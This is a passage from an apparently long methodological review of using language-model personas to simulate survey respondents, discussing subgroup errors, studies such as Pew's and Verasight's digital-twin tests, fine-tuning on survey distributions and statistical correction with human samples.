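The experiment does not fully separate the effect of writing a persona from the effect of playing it. A warm, detailed description might bring out the voting model's own lean even if the person described is politically typical. Swapping the models does not rule this out, since all six may have a similar lean. A stronger test would compare the model's descriptions with equally long ones that real people wrote about themselves.

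Some of what looks like a model's default views persisting under role-play may have come from the personas. A language model wrote the PersonaHub descriptions that clustered on the libertarian left, and another wrote the life stories of the partisans who drifted in debate. Model-written personas cannot explain the errors in studies that build personas from real survey respondents, as Bang, Kim and Min did.

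## What goes wrong when subgroups are simulated

Pollsters are more likely to need simulations for groups that ordinary polls reach poorly than for national opinion of the president, which many polls already measure. If rural women over 65 make up 2.5% of adults, a poll of 1,000 people includes about 25 of them. When opinion is evenly divided, a random sample of n people misses the true share by about 40/√n percentage points on average, which is eight points for 25 people. A model can quickly simulate thousands of these women, but its errors are usually larger for groups than for the whole country, and simulating more women does not reduce those errors.

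### What a pollster may want to know about a group

The faults described so far do different kinds of damage, depending on which quantity the pollster is after.

| Quantity | Example | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Group share | Percentage of Republicans who approve of new tariffs | The model's default answers persist, or the model plays a stereotype |
| Gap between groups | Black adults' approval of the president minus white adults' | The model gives the group label too much or too little weight |
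| Spread within a group | How divided older rural women are over abortion | Collapse onto the group's most common answer |
| Relation between two attitudes | Whether people who want stricter gun laws also want higher taxes | One trait, often party, drives every answer |

Accuracy on one of these quantities says little about the others. Write e_D and e_R for the errors in the simulated shares of Democrats and Republicans, and w_D and w_R for the two parties' proportions of the sample. Then

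error in the gap = e_D − e_R

error in the total = w_D e_D + w_R e_R

If a model makes both parties ten points too liberal, the gap between them is right but the total is off by ten. Errors in opposite directions can leave the total nearly correct but make the gap far too wide, as in the earlier example with simulated support of 98% and 4%. A pollster can therefore conclude from a correct total only that the weighted errors sum to zero.

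A simulation can match the share of people who give each answer and still get the correlations between attitudes wrong. Suppose party explains a proportion s of the variance in each of two attitudes, such as views on guns and taxes, and nothing else connects them. Each attitude then has a correlation of √s with party, and the two have a correlation of s with each other (if both lean the same way). If party explains 10% of the variance among real people but 50% among simulated ones, the correlation between the two attitudes rises from 0.1 to 0.5. A researcher using the simulated answers would conclude that views on guns and taxes are closely related, when among real people they are only weakly related.

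*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) lists overly coherent answers and overconfident effect sizes among the failures of simulated respondents. It also describes tests that changed one demographic detail of a persona at a time. The models reacted to every detail, and some of these effects had no support in the human data. A regression on simulated answers can therefore find group differences that don't exist, which is consistent with the unreliable regression coefficients in Bisbee and colleagues' *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*.

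### Pew's test of digital twins

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, whose surveys make up OpinionQA, published its own test of digital twins, which are simulated respondents each built from detailed data about one real person. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) examined whether the twins could duplicate the results of high-quality polls.

They concluded that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups and to portray some responses as nearly universal. Collapse can produce both errors. It can exaggerate differences when the groups' majorities disagree, and make a response look nearly universal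 when they agree.

Either a persistent liberal default or stereotyping could explain the larger errors for Republicans and Black adults. Pew's finding that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups favours stereotyping, because a default that pulls every group towards the same answers should make the groups more alike.

Pew depends on human interviews, so a verdict in favour of the twins would have been awkward for it. In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, Deane (2026) gives its policy as "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys" and says it does not use AI to create or model public opinion. However, academic researchers who don't sell surveys have reported similar faults, among them Shor, Kennedy and Austin, who also found larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats.

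### Verasight's first test

The most detailed public figures on simulated subgroups come from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of its own panel of human respondents. Verasight therefore has a commercial reason to find that simulation works poorly, but it publishes its prompts and question wording and reports where simulation did well.

For the first test, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) used personas based on 1,500 adults who had answered a Verasight survey in June 2025. Each persona had the person's age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party. OpenAI's models then answered as these people. The average error for the whole sample ranged from 4 points for GPT-4o mini to 23 points for the least accurate model. These are some of GPT-4o mini's results on Donald Trump's job performance.

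| Group and answer | Real respondents | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, disapprove | 55% | 60% |
| Black adults, disapprove | 70% | 85% |
| Young adults, disapprove | 68% | 76% |
| Adults aged 30–44, approve | 37% | 47% |

The model made young adults too hostile to Trump and the next age group too friendly, and such errors partly cancel in the total. The average error across the demographic groups Morris compared was eight points, twice the error for the whole sample. Later Verasight papers describe the same test less favourably. *Synthetic Sampling Report II* puts the average subgroup error at more than ten points even for Trump's approval, and *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* says that errors could reach 30 points in the smallest groups.

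The model also left out people without an opinion. On whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers can build more homes, 28% of real respondents were in favour, 43% preferred to leave the rules unchanged and 29% did not know. The simulated figures were 59%, 41% and 0%, which turned a plurality against the change into a majority in favour. The omission matters more for groups that follow politics less closely, because their members are more likely to have no view.

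### A twin that was not partisan enough

Verasight's later system, which it calls THESEUS, was an attempt to give simulation its best chance. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe how it works:

1. Draw 1,000 adult citizens from a large Census Bureau survey, with their real age, sex, race, education, income and location.
2. Assign each of them a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their own finances and a source of news. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews predict these from demographics and location.
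3. Have GPT-5.4 reason about each person and give a probability for every option of 16 questions.
4. Weight the results to match the population, as in an ordinary poll.

The opinions in step 2 are predictions, so strictly these are not twins of real people. The prompt also suggested rough rates of "don't know" answers, 2–5% for presidential approval and 18–35% for obscure policies, so the researchers partly supplied the undecided share that the earlier system had missed.

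The average error across all the questions was 6.6 points. The error was 1.8 points for the question about which party people would vote for in Congress and 2.1 for Trump's approval, close to the error expected from a second real poll of 1,000 people. It rose to 12.8 for the question about how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela, which took place after the model's training data ended.

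The errors by party were much larger, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. By the rule of thumb at the start of this section, a random sample of eight Democrats or twelve Republicans would be about as accurate. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people might include 300 Democrats, and chance alone would make the results for them off by a little over two points.

These errors ran in the opposite direction from those in most earlier studies. The simulated Republicans were not right-leaning enough and the simulated Democrats were not left-leaning enough, so both parties' answers were too close to an even split. The two errors partly cancelled out in the total.

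### Why some systems widen gaps and others narrow them

The way the researcher asks for answers probably explains some of the difference. In 2025 Morris told the model to return the most likely response for the persona, which turns a 70% majority among similar people into near-unanimity. THESEUS asked for probabilities, so the minority's answers could appear as well. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Bang, Kim and Min worked with answer distributions from two of their models and still found partisan gaps that were too wide.

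A more specific cause may lie in step 2 of THESEUS, where separate statistical models predicted party, ideology and vote from demographics and location. If these predictions were made independently, conservative Trump voters will be far more common among simulated Democrats than among real ones. In a hypothetical town, half the residents are Democrats and half are Republicans, demographics do not differ by party, and everybody votes for their own party. The president's approval is 5% among Democrats and 90% among Republicans. Separate predictions would give half of the simulated Democrats a Republican vote and half of the simulated Republicans a Democratic one. If the language model gives each of these mixed people a 50% chance of approving and matches the real rates for everyone else, approval will be 27.5% among simulated Democrats and 70% among simulated Republicans.

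| | Democrats | Republicans | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 5% | 90% | 47.5% | 85 points |
| Simulated | 27.5% | 70% | 48.8% | 42.5 points |

The gap halves even though the language model answers sensibly for every person it is given. The total barely changes. The effect would be smaller in practice, because real demographics predict party to some extent.

This explanation would also resolve a result that Morris and colleagues call paradoxical, although they do not propose it themselves. THESEUS did not pull Black voters, young people or college graduates towards an even split, even though these groups lean heavily towards one party. Their race, age and education came from real census records, whereas their party was predicted. The explanation also fits the wider gaps that Bang, Kim and Min found, because their personas used the party and ideology of real respondents.

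The errors also vary with the topic of the question. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), three leading models answered questions from ten American and Canadian surveys as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. The models erased differences between groups in experiences such as access to services, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on other questions. Their answers rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most.

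*When LLMs Speak for Groups* also reports that giving every group the survey's average answer would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. This can happen because the average is wrong for a group only by that group's distance from it, which on many questions is a few points. A persona improves on the average only if its own error is smaller than that distance. A persona that is off by eight points is more accurate than the average for a group 30 points away from it, but less accurate for a group five points away.

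Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The three models also distorted groups in different ways, sometimes misrepresenting the same group in different directions on the same question. A correction designed for one model may therefore make another worse.

*Necessary for What?* (2026) finds that its models mostly made groups look more alike than they are. They flattened or even reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply by religion and ethnic origin. But they preserved differences in circumstances, which seems to conflict with what Ratto reports about access to services. One possible reason is that some circumstances, such as a 75-year-old being retired, follow almost directly from a profile, while others, such as trouble getting a doctor's appointment, do not.

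### More simulated respondents, the same error

In a real poll, pollsters can reduce error for a small group by interviewing more of its members. Simulated respondents do not work this way, because their error has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + σ²/n

Here σ² is the variance of a single simulated answer around the model's average, n is the number of simulated respondents, and the bias is the difference between the model's average and the group's true average. Adding respondents shrinks only the variance term. As n grows, the estimate converges to the model's average, however far that is from the true one.

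Suppose the simulated answers to a yes-or-no question split evenly and have a bias of 6.7 points. With 500 simulated respondents, random error is about 2.2 points, and the typical error (the square root of the sum of the squared bias and squared random error) is 7.1. With 5,000, random error falls to 0.7 and the typical error to 6.7, and adding more respondents barely lowers it further. When Verasight raised the number of agents in THESEUS from 500 to 5,000, the average error went from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Errors stayed at about 11 points by party and a little over seven by race, age and education.

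A large simulated sample can also make pollsters too confident. The usual formula gives a poll of 5,000 people a margin of error of 1.4 points, but here the actual error is nearly five times as large. A pollster who simulates 25,000 older rural women could report a margin well below one point and still be wrong by 15 points.

*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that getting the mix of sex, age and region exactly right does not remove the bias either. Combining models might help if their mistakes were independent. When Morris and colleagues averaged a GPT model with a Claude model, the overall error barely changed, which suggests that the two share many biases. The polling site 50+1 leaves synthetic polls out of its averages for a similar reason. Simulations often draw on the same public text and sometimes on earlier polls, so including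 them would risk building the models' bias into the average.

### The Senate races of 2026

Most tests of simulated voters use past elections, whose results may be in a model's training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoids this problem because the company finalised its forecasts for 14 competitive races five weeks before the vote. Verasight drew 1,000 personas per state from a population model calibrated to the 2024 result and to Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol then generated each persona's voting intentions.

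| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages of the same date |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The two methods differed by only one race in winners called, out of just 14 races. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that pre-election polls in general also understated the Democrats' advantage, so the error towards Republicans was not unique to simulation. Once each method's average error is removed, the synthetic forecasts are still off by about 6.0 points and the polls by 5.1, so the simulation was also somewhat worse at predicting differences between states.

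These simulated voters were too Republican, even though language models lean liberal by default. Subtracting a few points from the Democrats to correct for that lean would have made the forecasts worse. The error may have arisen because the population model started from an election that Trump had won, and personas with fixed traits are slow to reflect a national swing. The errors were largest among young voters, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. These voters have no firm partisan habit from which a model could infer their choice.

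Verasight also compared the simulated groups with a large survey of voters. The simulation got the direction of most demographic divides right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made them too small. These divides were between demographic groups, so separately predicted party labels cannot explain all of the narrowing. The divides may also have shrunk because the model's stated probabilities avoided extremes.

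### Twins built from 500 answers

If short personas lead to stereotypes, detailed data about each person might prevent them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* with people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. GPT-4.1 received all of a person's answers, then responded to new questions as that person. The real people answered the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on topics ranging from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation.

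Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, with that distance measured as a share of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers to a question track differences between people.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts, including party | 0.746 | 0.15 |
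| All answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The model's general knowledge accounts for nearly nine tenths of the improvement over random answers. Compared with 14 demographic facts, the hundreds of extra answers made the twins slightly better at ranking people but no more accurate. Replacing GPT-4.1 with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made little difference. The best correlation in any version was 0.23.

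Peng and colleagues describe five distortions, two of which matter directly for subgroups. The first is too little individuality, as the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The second is stereotyping, since a twin's answers were closer to those of a persona given only demographic facts than to those of the person it was modelled on. Adding personal detail therefore does not restore the disagreement within a group.

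The third distortion is uneven accuracy, as twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The result for moderates makes sense if the model's default pulls every twin towards an unremarkable answer, since this reduces accuracy least for people who would give such an answer themselves. The people whom simulations are supposed to help pollsters reach often would not give such answers.

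The fourth is ideological bias. In their answers, the twins were more willing than people to pay taxes for healthcare and to have government regulate fees, but also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and more inclined to say that people should take care of themselves, so the bias does not follow a simple left-right pattern. The last is excessive rationality. The twins correctly answered factual questions that the people they were modelled on got wrong, so a simulated group would appear better informed than the real one. Scimex, which carries the news release for the study's publication in *Science Advances*, also describes the twins as more optimistic than people about technology.

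The twins' averages were also poor, differing from the human mean by 0.352 standard deviations on average. The mean of n random people has an average squared error of σ²/n, which equals (0.352σ)² when n is about eight. Peng and colleagues round this to ten, but even eight is an overestimate, because averaging the twins' errors before squaring them understates their average squared error.

### Countries as subgroups

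Outside the United States, the obvious subgroup is often a country. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used two small open models from Qwen and Llama to simulate 685 participants in each of 30 countries from the European Social Survey. Each persona drew on 20 facts, such as age, income and left-right position, and answered 42 questions.

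For each question, Wang compared the 30 simulated country averages with the real ones. When Qwen's personas contained only gender and age, the typical correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. With the full profile it was 0.44, so the other details didn't improve the match and may have made it worse. When the personas named the wrong country, the answers matched the respondents' real country less well than when they named none.

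Even with the country specified, the model barely predicted how its inhabitants' answers differed. Within countries, the typical correlation between simulated and real answers was at most 0.03, whereas an ordinary regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. In a repeated run, 95% of the variation among simulated people from the same country was random noise. The simulated answers also varied only about 0.6 times as much as real people's.

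Differences between countries shrank even more. With the full profile, the simulated country averages varied only 0.28 times as much as the real ones. Estimating each country's average from those of its neighbours, without a language model, ranked the countries slightly better than the full simulation did, and the typical error was less than a third as large (5.6% of the answer scale against 18%).

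On some questions the model ranked the countries nearly backwards. The correlation was worst, at −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Wang traced most of these reversals to answer scales that showed only numbers, with low numbers meaning agreement. Labelling the two ends of the scale in words largely removed the problem, so an apparent prejudice about certain countries can be a formatting error.

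Both models date from 2024 and have eight billion parameters or fewer, so these results probably understate what current models can do. Suchecki and Florès tested larger commercial models on the same survey, and those matched individuals better, with a correlation of up to 0.28, though the personas in that test also included personal values.

### The case for simulation

Defenders of simulation acknowledge these faults. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) lists diversity, bias and sycophancy among five challenges and argues that all five are tractable. Polls of humans have errors too. According to Morris and colleagues, only about 0.5–2% of Americans whom pollsters contact complete an interview. For a group that polls barely reach, the realistic alternative to simulation may be 25 interviews or none.

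Some of the results above are good. THESEUS nearly matched a real poll on two frequently asked political questions, and the Senate forecasts were less than two points worse than polling averages. Asking the model to reason through each persona before answering cut THESEUS's average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Wang also mentions that GPT-4 successfully predicted the effects of treatments in 70 American survey experiments. A model can predict how a new wording or argument will change opinion without getting the initial level of opinion right.

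The most encouraging evidence on groups comes from simulations based on people's detailed accounts of themselves. Wang cites work by Park and colleagues in which agents built from interviews or surveys matched people's answers 82–86% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports that such material reduced most of the five distortions but did not fully remove them. Accuracy varied less by education, income and ideology than it did with demographic personas. Simulations built from both interviews and surveys agreed more often with the person than with a prediction from demographics alone, which is direct evidence against mere stereotyping.

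Peng and colleagues had more than 500 answers per person and found much weaker results than the earlier interview study, partly because the two studies measured different things. By their account, the interview study calculated correlations across questions for each person, while they calculated them across people for each question. The first kind of correlation can be high even if the model can't distinguish between individuals. For example, nearly everyone says that family matters to them, and few people trust strangers with their house keys. A model that gives those same two answers for everyone will match nearly everyone's pattern across questions, but its answers won't show who trusts strangers more. Wang's results show the same effect. The correlation is 0.82 when all questions and countries are pooled, but typically 0.44 for a single question.

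The correlation across people is the relevant one for subgroups, because a pollster who asks about Republicans wants to know how they differ from everyone else on a given question. Peng and colleagues also note that the interview data are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. If someone has talked about their religion for ten minutes, a model's correct answer about their churchgoing is closer to recall than to prediction. The method may still be worth using, but it requires long interviews with members of the groups that pollsters find hard to reach.

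## Methods that go beyond role-play

Long interviews are one of several remedies researchers have tried because plain persona prompts fall short. Others change the question, the model or the final estimate. In practice, these remedies differ mainly in how much data they need from real people, especially whether they need human answers to the exact question the pollster wants to ask. A method that needs those answers cannot replace a survey, but it may make a small one more precise.

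| Method | Fault it mainly targets | Human answers needed to the question being asked |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews or long questionnaires | Narrow spread and exaggerated gaps | None |
| A person's answers to other questions | Stereotyped answers | None in principle |
| Personas with invented predispositions | Exaggerated gaps and excess correlation | Overall results, preferably by party |
| Reworded questions | Socially approved answers and collapse | None |
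| Stated percentages | Collapse | None |
| A base model | Collapse and lean | None |
| Fine-tuning on survey distributions | Lean and collapse | None |
| Statistical correction | Error in one estimate, whatever its cause | A random sample of people |

### What people say about themselves

The most detailed test of interviews is the November 2026 version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Software interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. Claude Opus 5.5 then responded as each person to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey. Its prompt contained either demographic facts, the interview transcript, the person's answers to other survey questions, or both the transcript and those answers. The researchers withheld the questions to be predicted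 and dropped 27 that overlapped with the interview.

| | Demographic facts | Interview and survey answers | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the person's own | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (same person two weeks later) |
| Standard deviation of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two attitudes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

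The simulation based on demographic facts was hardly more accurate than giving everyone the sample's most common answer, which was right 59.3% of the time. The richer material removed about 60% of the excess correlation with ideology, though the simulated people were still more ideological than the real ones. There was almost no liberal lean to correct, since the demographic simulation was 0.03 standard deviations too liberal on 92 questions related to ideology.

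The interviews may not need to last two hours. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, the accuracy of simulations based on interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions, and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten.

The results for groups are mixed. Using interviews and survey answers together cut the difference in accuracy between the best and worst predicted ideological groups from 7.9 to 5.2 points, which is also the difference in people's own consistency. Using interviews alone widened the difference in accuracy between racial groups by 1.8 points. These figures measure how often the model matched individuals, and the researchers warn that a simulation can match individuals well and still get the spread of answers across the population wrong.

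The method works on questions nobody has asked before, but the pollster must first interview a good sample of the group. The researchers paid participants $60 for a two-hour interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Once people have agreed to the interview, asking them one more question directly costs very little, so the researchers recommend the method for simulations that will serve many purposes. Three of them later founded a company that develops such simulations.

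A cheaper version uses answers people have already given in a survey. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave open models five demographic facts about each respondent in a Taiwanese election survey, along with the person's answers to 28 questions. The models predicted the person's answers to 14 others. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was exactly right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, a conventional statistical model, reached 58.3% after training on about 960 other respondents' answers to the same 14 questions.

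The models' average accuracy ranged from 67% on which party would best improve welfare to 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. The random forest got 56% right on the Taiwan question. Ku and colleagues suggest that safety training makes language models hedge on such a sensitive topic. That seems doubtful to me, because hedging should pull answers towards the middle, and the answers from two of the three models were more spread out than those of real people.

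The prompts in this study also included population-wide answer distributions, presumably for the questions being predicted, so the results do not show how well the method would work on a new question. They also provide little evidence about small groups, because each question had only about 600 respondents.

### Invented differences between respondents

Pollsters often have no detailed records of the people they want to simulate. Bang and colleagues, who found that partisan gaps in three models were 1.4 to 2.2 times too wide, propose making up the missing individuality. Their procedure has four steps:

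1. Give each persona a level of political engagement, priorities among six values such as tradition and security, and departures from its party's usual position on particular issues. Chance decides these traits, but less engaged personas depart from the party line more often.
2. Ask the model the survey questions and read off the probability of each answer.
3. Raise these probabilities to a power of about 6.7 and rescale them, so that a 60/40 split becomes 94/6.
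4. Shift the answers up or down the scale until the totals match published survey results, preferably within each party.

One such persona is a strong Democrat who seldom follows politics. Compared with most people of similar politics, this persona is somewhat more conservative on climate change but noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. The third step deliberately makes each persona's answers nearly certain, which is reasonable here because disagreement within a party comes from differences between its personas.

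On the 14-question survey, correlations between unrelated issues were 1.10 times as strong among Qwen personas built this way as among people. They were 1.66 times as strong among plain demographic personas that were given the same party totals and made about as consistent. The new personas also changed sides on an issue about as often as people did when asked twice (7.4% of the time against 8.1%). Attributes with no political meaning, such as hobbies, did not produce the improvement, so longer prompts alone do not explain it.

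The partisan gap is also right, but only because the fourth step copies it from real data, so the method cannot estimate how far apart the parties are on a question no pollster has asked. It needs less real data for repeated questions. When Bang and colleagues used totals from 2022 to simulate the 2024 General Social Survey, their personas still had the smallest correlation errors among methods with human-level consistency.

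The settings Bang and colleagues chose on one survey also worked on two others and on a second open model. The results were worse for GPT-6.1-Sol, which tended to apply the same position to every question on an issue. With party totals supplied, simply telling its personas that people often hold mixed views worked better. Bang and colleagues calibrated and compared groups by party, so their results do not establish accuracy for smaller groups.

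### Changes to the wording and the task

Survey respondents sometimes give the answer that others would approve of, and psychologists reduce this by asking indirectly. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tried the same with language models in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*. They reworded ten questions from the American National Election Studies, removing words such as "good" and "bad" and asking what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think. Where possible, they also asked about a policy rather than a group of people.

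The team measured the difference between simulated and human answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Rewording lowered GPT-4.1 mini's average divergence from 0.103 to 0.079. On a question about whether greater racial diversity makes the country better or worse, the model had given nearly every persona the same answer, and rewording lowered the divergence from 0.254 to 0.186. Other wordings increased the average divergence, including a preamble that asked for honest answers and promised not to judge them, which raised it to 0.148.

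The benefit varied by model and topic. Rewording brought the answers closer to people's on nine of the ten questions for the smaller Llama 3.1 model and six for GPT-4.1 mini, but produced significant improvements on only two for the larger Llama. On income inequality, it made GPT-4.1 mini less accurate in both the 2020 and 2024 surveys. Rewording improved the answers on racial diversity and refugees and worsened those on income inequality, whether the team divided respondents by race, party or any of five other traits.

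A pollster can reword a question without human answers but needs some to check whether the new wording helped. Chapala and colleagues' study also leaves open whether rewording corrects partisan gaps. They drew each persona's traits independently, which can by itself narrow the gap between simulated parties.

Several of the earlier studies asked the model to estimate the percentage of a group that would choose each answer, rather than to answer as a member of the group. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) gives an example output of 31% for the first option, 4% for the second, 30% for the third and 35% for the fourth. Asking for percentages targets collapse directly, because the model can report a minority view without having to produce it at random. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*,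 found that models described a group's opinions more accurately than they simulated them.

A pollster can ask a model to state percentages for any topic or group, because this requires no human answers to the question. But the percentages can contain stereotypes, as GPT-4's estimates of the two parties' positions did. The best model in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* was only as accurate as a very small poll. Percentages for small groups are also hard to check because the human figures for those groups are imprecise.

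Percentages also do not show which opinions go together. A program can turn them into individual answers by drawing at random, but drawing separately for each question loses most of the connections between a person's views. When Bang and colleagues did this with each party's actual percentages, the correlations between unrelated issues were only half as strong as in people's own answers.

*Speak vs. Know* (2026) raises a different objection. For a large fraction of questions, the answer a model estimated to be most common in a group was not the one it was most likely to give when it answered. The paper proposes a compromise that keeps the shape of the estimated distribution but ties its most common answer to the model's own behaviour. This makes sense for predicting a deployed model's answers, but in polling it could bring back the default lean that asking for percentages was meant to avoid.

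### Base models and training on survey results

Even if preference tuning causes much of the collapse, the earlier results give little reason to expect that using a base model will be enough, since base models often spread their answers almost evenly whatever the question. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, tested seven small base models and their tuned versions on simulated German voters and found that the models did not reproduce the variety of real voters, particularly across demographic groups.

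Base models are more useful as a starting point for further training. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP from 3,229 Pew questions, none of them in OpinionQA. For each question, it gives the opinion distributions of 22 groups. They trained base models to reproduce these distributions when the prompt named the group, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group's distribution and the model's:

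loss = Σ p_human(a) ln[p_human(a) / p_model(a)]

If a group splits 60/40, a model that splits 50/50 has a loss of 0.02, and one that splits 99/1 has a loss of about 1.2. The loss therefore heavily penalises collapse onto one answer, whereas in preference tuning such collapse can be the best policy.

The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the 22 groups' predicted and real answers. The General Social Survey questions come from a different polling organisation than the training data.

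| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best persona prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training brought the predictions much closer to people's answers on questions the model had not seen, although the remaining error was about three times that of a second human sample. In Llama 2 7B, the distance between predictions and answers fell from 0.196 to 0.105 for Republicans and from 0.172 to 0.099 for Democrats, which narrowed the difference between the parties from 0.024 to 0.006. This is unusually direct evidence that a method can reduce a partisan disparity without having human answers to the questions being asked.

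The improvement was nearly as large for groups absent from the training data, such as people over 65. But each of these groups is defined by a single trait. Suh and colleagues leave combinations of traits as an open question, so a pollster has no direct evidence that the method works for a group such as rural women over 65.

SubPOP training did less well in a later test by Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, which used two newer Pew questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. The average answer was off by 45% and 33% of its true value, respectively, compared with 48% and 31% for prompts with demographic facts. The weaker result may be partly because this team simulated individuals described by 25 facts, while SubPOP teaches a model about whole groups.

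Training on data from individuals can do better if human answers to the target questions are available. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, the open model Qwen3.5-27B learned from other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the questions being predicted. It then matched 75.2% of a new person's answers, more than Claude Opus 5.5 did without such training. When trained the same way but with only demographic facts about each person, it matched 62.2%.

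Methods that aim for variety do not always match how much a group's real answers vary. Modular Pluralism trains several models on the writing of different communities and uses another model to combine their views. Suh and colleagues found that it identified a group's most common answer much more often than a plain persona prompt did. But its average distance from the groups' real answers on OpinionQA was 0.285, much worse than the 0.178 from splitting responses evenly across the answer options. They also note that most work on training models to represent diverse preferences still uses comparisons between pairs of answers, not the share of a group that gives each one.

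SubPOP's loss treats each question separately, so a model may correctly predict the share of respondents choosing each answer but miss how answers to different questions are related. Bang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations between answers in the World Values Survey.

### Correcting the estimate with a human sample

The remaining approach accepts that the simulation is wrong and measures by how much. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, describe it under its usual name, prediction-powered inference. The pollster needs a large file of background facts about the population, such as census records, and a random sample of people who answer the question. The model simulates everyone in the file and everyone in the sample. Then

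estimate = average simulated answer in the file + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in the sample

If the model is too liberal by the same average amount in both terms, the second term cancels the bias in the first. With f as a simulated answer and y as a human one, the expected value of the estimate is E(f) + E(y) − E(f) = E(y), so the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the model is.

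In an invented example, a model simulates 10,000 people, and 62% of them support a policy. In a random sample of 400 real people, 48% support it, but the model's simulated answers for those same 400 give 60%. The correction is 48 − 60 = −12 points, so the estimate is 62 − 12 = 50%. This is 2 points above the survey's 48% because the model's simulated support is 2 points lower in the sample than in the population.

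This correction improves on the survey alone only if the model predicts individuals well enough. Suppose that in the sample the person and the simulation both support the policy in 40% of cases, neither does in 32%, only the simulation does in 20%, and only the person does in 8%. The differences between human and simulated answers then have a variance of 0.266, compared with 0.250 for the human answers themselves. The correction therefore removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise than the survey alone.

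The pollster can solve this by giving the simulation less weight, multiplying every simulated answer in both terms of the formula by a number λ between 0 and 1. The model's bias still cancels, and the pollster can use the human sample to find the λ that gives the smallest variance, which is about 0.45 in this example.

| Estimate | Support | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 62% | 0.5 points, plus an unknown bias |
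| Survey of 400 alone | 48% | 2.5 points |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 50% | 2.6 points |
| Corrected, λ = 0.45 | 48.9% | 2.2 points |

The last estimate is as precise as a survey of 500 people. With a large file and the best λ, the effective sample size is multiplied by 1/(1 − R²), where R is the correlation between simulated and human answers. The example's R of 0.46 is optimistic. The best correlation Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins was 0.23, which would increase the effective sample size by only about 6%.

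Gains in practice have been about that size. Krsteski and colleagues tested the correction with 100 human answers on the two Pew questions and one about diet, using four small models. The table shows averages over the three questions. Error is the difference from the true mean as a share of that mean, and gain is the change in effective sample size compared with the 100 answers alone.

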